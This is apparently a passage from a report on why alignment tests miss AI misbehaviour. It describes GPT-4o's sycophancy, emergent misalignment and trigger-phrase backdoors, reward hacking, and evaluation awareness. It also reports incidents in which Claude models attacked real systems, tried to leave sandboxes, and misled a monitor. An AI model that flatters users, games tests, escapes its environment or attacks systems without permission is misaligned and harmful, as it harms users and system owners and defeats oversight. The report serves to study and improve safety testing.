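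Some researchers have proposed models that pass lists of numbers, instead of words, from one reasoning step to the next. A monitor could not read such a model's reasoning, though it could still check the model's actions, which worked better in the Mythos 5 case. There is little direct evidence about how these models would do on alignment tests. Existing models raise a milder form of the problem. METR (2025) thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious, but considered this unlikely. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, lists opaque reasoning among the abilities to assess.

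Of the systems in the table, only models that reason without text would require a change in architecture. Agent teams and long-running agents can be ordinary language models run in new software. Tests designed for chat can therefore go out of date even if the dominant architecture stays the same.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company knew something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

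OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's tests before the release. These included question sets on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety tests focused mostly on malicious users but also covered the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked with the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions.

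The question sets looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The release process had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. OpenAI already knew about the risk. Its published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the problem in GPT-4o for some time, and the company had research projects on related issues such as emotional reliance.

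The A/B test was especially unlikely to catch the problem because it measured users' approval, which the model had already been partly trained to win. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this signal probably made the model more agreeable by weakening the influence of the main signal. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well on such a test because it flatters them.

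Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics were good, to give more weight to staff's conversations with a model, and to let volunteers try some models early.

Model-centric design is a poor explanation for the gap in the tests, because a sycophancy test fits easily into a short chat and GPT-4o could have taken one. OpenAI says that personal advice had not been a primary focus, although people were using ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year earlier. Its safety tests focused mainly on people with bad intentions, but this harm came from a model that was too agreeable with ordinary users.

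### Narrow training with broad effects

Testers may also overlook bad behaviour because it seems to have nothing to do with what the model learned. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the reply contained code with a security flaw but didn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned. Some said AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

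The flawed code alone did not cause this effect, since the model did not become broadly misaligned when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. In another version of the experiment, the training replies contained flaws only when the prompt included a particular phrase. The resulting model misbehaved when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise, so it would have seemed normal to a tester who didn't know the phrase.

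Standard tests would have caught part of the change. The model trained on insecure code gave more false answers on TruthfulQA, which might have made testers suspicious. But it still refused most harmful requests, so a benchmark of refusals would have shown little. It was an experimental model that no company had prepared for release. The experiment is good evidence that a narrow set of tests can miss a broad change, but it does not show how often release tests do so.

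One explanation is that the training strengthens a kind of character the model already learned from its original training texts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that this kind of training strengthened a pattern of internal activity they linked to a "toxic persona". Directly strengthening the pattern made a model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better.

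*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examined why the damage is uneven. A model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also shifted this activity in fairly similar directions for the training prompts and the test questions, which may be how the effect spreads. The researchers tried different learning schedules but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. If the predictions are reliable, testers could look for the questions on which a particular model is most vulnerable instead of giving every model the same list.

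Anthropic obtained a related result after training a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the scoring. It then gave the variant a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with no honest solution. The variant attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. This suggests that faults in training tasks can lead to serious misbehaviour elsewhere, which is a reason to inspect the training as well as test the finished model.

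### Telling a test from real use

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, threatens any test that assumes the model will behave the same in use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench*, using 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each record, such as whether its main purpose was to get useful output or to measure the model. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

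Each model's result is how often it gives a random test record a higher score than a random record of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did better than the company's older ones. In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported up to 83% on an older collection and up to 95% on agent tasks.

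The models may partly be responding to writing style. Li and colleagues found that every model rated records of real use as more authentic when Claude had written the replies than when GPT or Gemini had. Which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in scores. If a collection draws its real conversations mostly from one company's models, this could make a model look better or worse at recognising tests than it is.

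A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. Li and colleagues review earlier studies that looked for unprompted remarks about being tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in up to a third of runs designed to provoke scheming, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are lower bounds on how often the models recognised a test, because a model may do so without writing it down.

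The effect of test awareness on behaviour is harder to establish. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 open models and treats recognising a test as a separate question from acting differently because of it. Several teams have strengthened or suppressed internal signals linked to awareness and found that safety-related behaviour changed. This is good evidence that awareness can affect behaviour, but it does not show how much awareness changes the results of an ordinary test.

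Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises suggest that a model can behave worse when it recognises a test, although people usually worry that it will behave better. In every run where a model did something severely harmful, it had treated the situation as fake in some way in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it described the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. A test that looks fake may therefore make a model seem more dangerous than it would be in a situation it recognised as real.

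The Mythos 5 incident happened on the real internet, but the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the record and added clearer signs that the environment was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. A model's statements about its situation are therefore weak evidence of why it acts. Anthropic suggests that training may have contributed, because many training tasks are simulations and a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

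For Opus 4.7, permission mattered more than realism. The model had already recognised that the company was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise. Anthropic re-ran it with different additions to the record:

| Addition | Re-runs in which it accessed or attacked the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A domain registration showing a years-old business | 67% |
| A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
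| A stronger note in the instructions prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of these re-runs only read pages or data, but about 21% of the unmodified ones went further, for instance by changing data or trying to bypass a login. Making the test more realistic would have made little difference to Opus 4.7, but leaving permission unclear would have revealed much more.

### METR's doubts about a reassuring conclusion

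Developers use alignment tests to argue that their models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. One of its main claims is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, so they could not secretly undermine Anthropic's checks. If that is right, finding no signs of a serious hidden problem is good evidence that there isn't one. Several later steps in the argument depend on this claim and would be much weaker if it were wrong. Anthropic lists that possibility among the report's limitations, and adds that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

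Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

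The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but removed nothing. An earlier review by METR (2026) had raised a similar concern about Claude Opus 4.6, that evaluation awareness might have weakened its alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. A more capable successor to a well-aligned model might also be safe if its training is similar. But if a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do catastrophic harm, every improvement in capability weakens that protection, and the tests may not show when it is gone.

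### Tests added after each failure

In response to these failures, OpenAI added sycophancy tests, and Anthropic made three new scenarios a standard part of its testing before release: hacking exercises with no permitted solution, tasks that a model can't finish without leaving its isolated environment, and the simulated attack on Hugging Face. These tests make developers less likely to miss the same problems again, but Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier tests did not predict the incidents and that other gaps probably remain.

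Better alignment tests could have changed which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. Anthropic had made two versions, only one of which was trained on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish. The version without this training did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found it much more usable, and, as with GPT-4o, people's preference for the model outweighed a weak warning. Anthropic released that version and now considers the choice a mistake.

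A later experiment tested for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version trained with a broader set of alignment tasks averaged about 2.8. The new test detected a difference that the old ones had left uncertain, although the two comparisons did not use exactly the same training.

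To cover more situations than people can script, Anthropic uses an automated auditor, and it has released a version called Petri. The auditor is a language model that constructs a scenario, supplies the messages and the results of the tested model's commands, and changes its approach as the run continues. Another model can then grade the record. The hacking exercise had 150 runs, and Anthropic measured how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving someone. The results for some of the models were:

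| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave its isolated environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was by far the worst in the hacking exercise, which fits its behaviour in the real incident. But Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its environment more often, and Mythos 5.1 was second worst in the first column and best in the second. A developer who ran only one of these scenarios could reach quite different conclusions about which model was safer, depending on which one they ran.

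The percentages don't show how often these models would misbehave in ordinary use. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users create similar conditions. Anthropic also warns that details of the auditor affect the results, so it hesitates to rank the models precisely.

Replaying the real incidents avoids some of these problems. Anthropic gave each model the record up to a moment just before a harmful step and checked whether it took that step. On the Mythos 5 record, Mythos 5 held back only about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Opus 5 every time. On the record from an unreleased research model, however, Opus 5 almost never held back. Replays also show only the next step, after a long series of actions that another model took.

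Better scores on alignment tests may not reflect better behaviour. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Anthropic now both trains and tests models on impossible tasks, so some of the progress could come from familiarity. However, biased reasoning had already declined in the newest models before Anthropic began tracking it closely, so the company could not have been training them to pass that test. This is evidence that familiarity does not explain all of the progress.

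### Would an automated auditor miss the same things?

An auditor and the model it tests are often both language models, sometimes from the same company. They may have been trained on many of the same texts, so the auditor may not produce the situations in which the tested model goes wrong. It may also treat the same bad justifications as valid. The monitor misled by Mythos 5's reasoning was another Claude model, and it did far better without access to that reasoning. The auditor's writing can also reveal the test. Anthropic found that some messages from its simulated humans read as if a language model had written them, which gave the tested model good evidence that the scenario was fake.

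Other results suggest that even closely related models don't share every blind spot. In Li and colleagues' experiment, models gave conversations written by their own family nearly the same average score as conversations written by others, 0.498 compared with 0.521. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands from the incident, without the earlier reasoning. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the attack, so the mistake depended at least partly on the preceding context.

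This is encouraging for grading but less so for inventing scenarios. A fresh copy could interpret evidence from a real incident, whereas an auditor has to come up with the incident beforehand. The auditor did find high rates of harm in the hacking exercise, but Anthropic had chosen that scenario after the real attacks, so the result is much weaker evidence that the auditor would have come up with the situation on its own.

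Researchers could measure shared blind spots by having people and an auditor search the same model for failures separately. Suppose the people find 20 kinds of failure, the auditor finds 30, and 15 appear on both lists. If the two searches are independent and every failure is equally easy to find, the estimated total is 20 × 30 / 15, or 40. Together they have found 35, so about five remain. If people and the auditor tend to miss the same failures, the lists will overlap more than independent searches would, and the true total will be higher than 40. Adding auditors from other companies, and comparing all the lists with failures that later appear in real use, would show how far the estimate falls short.
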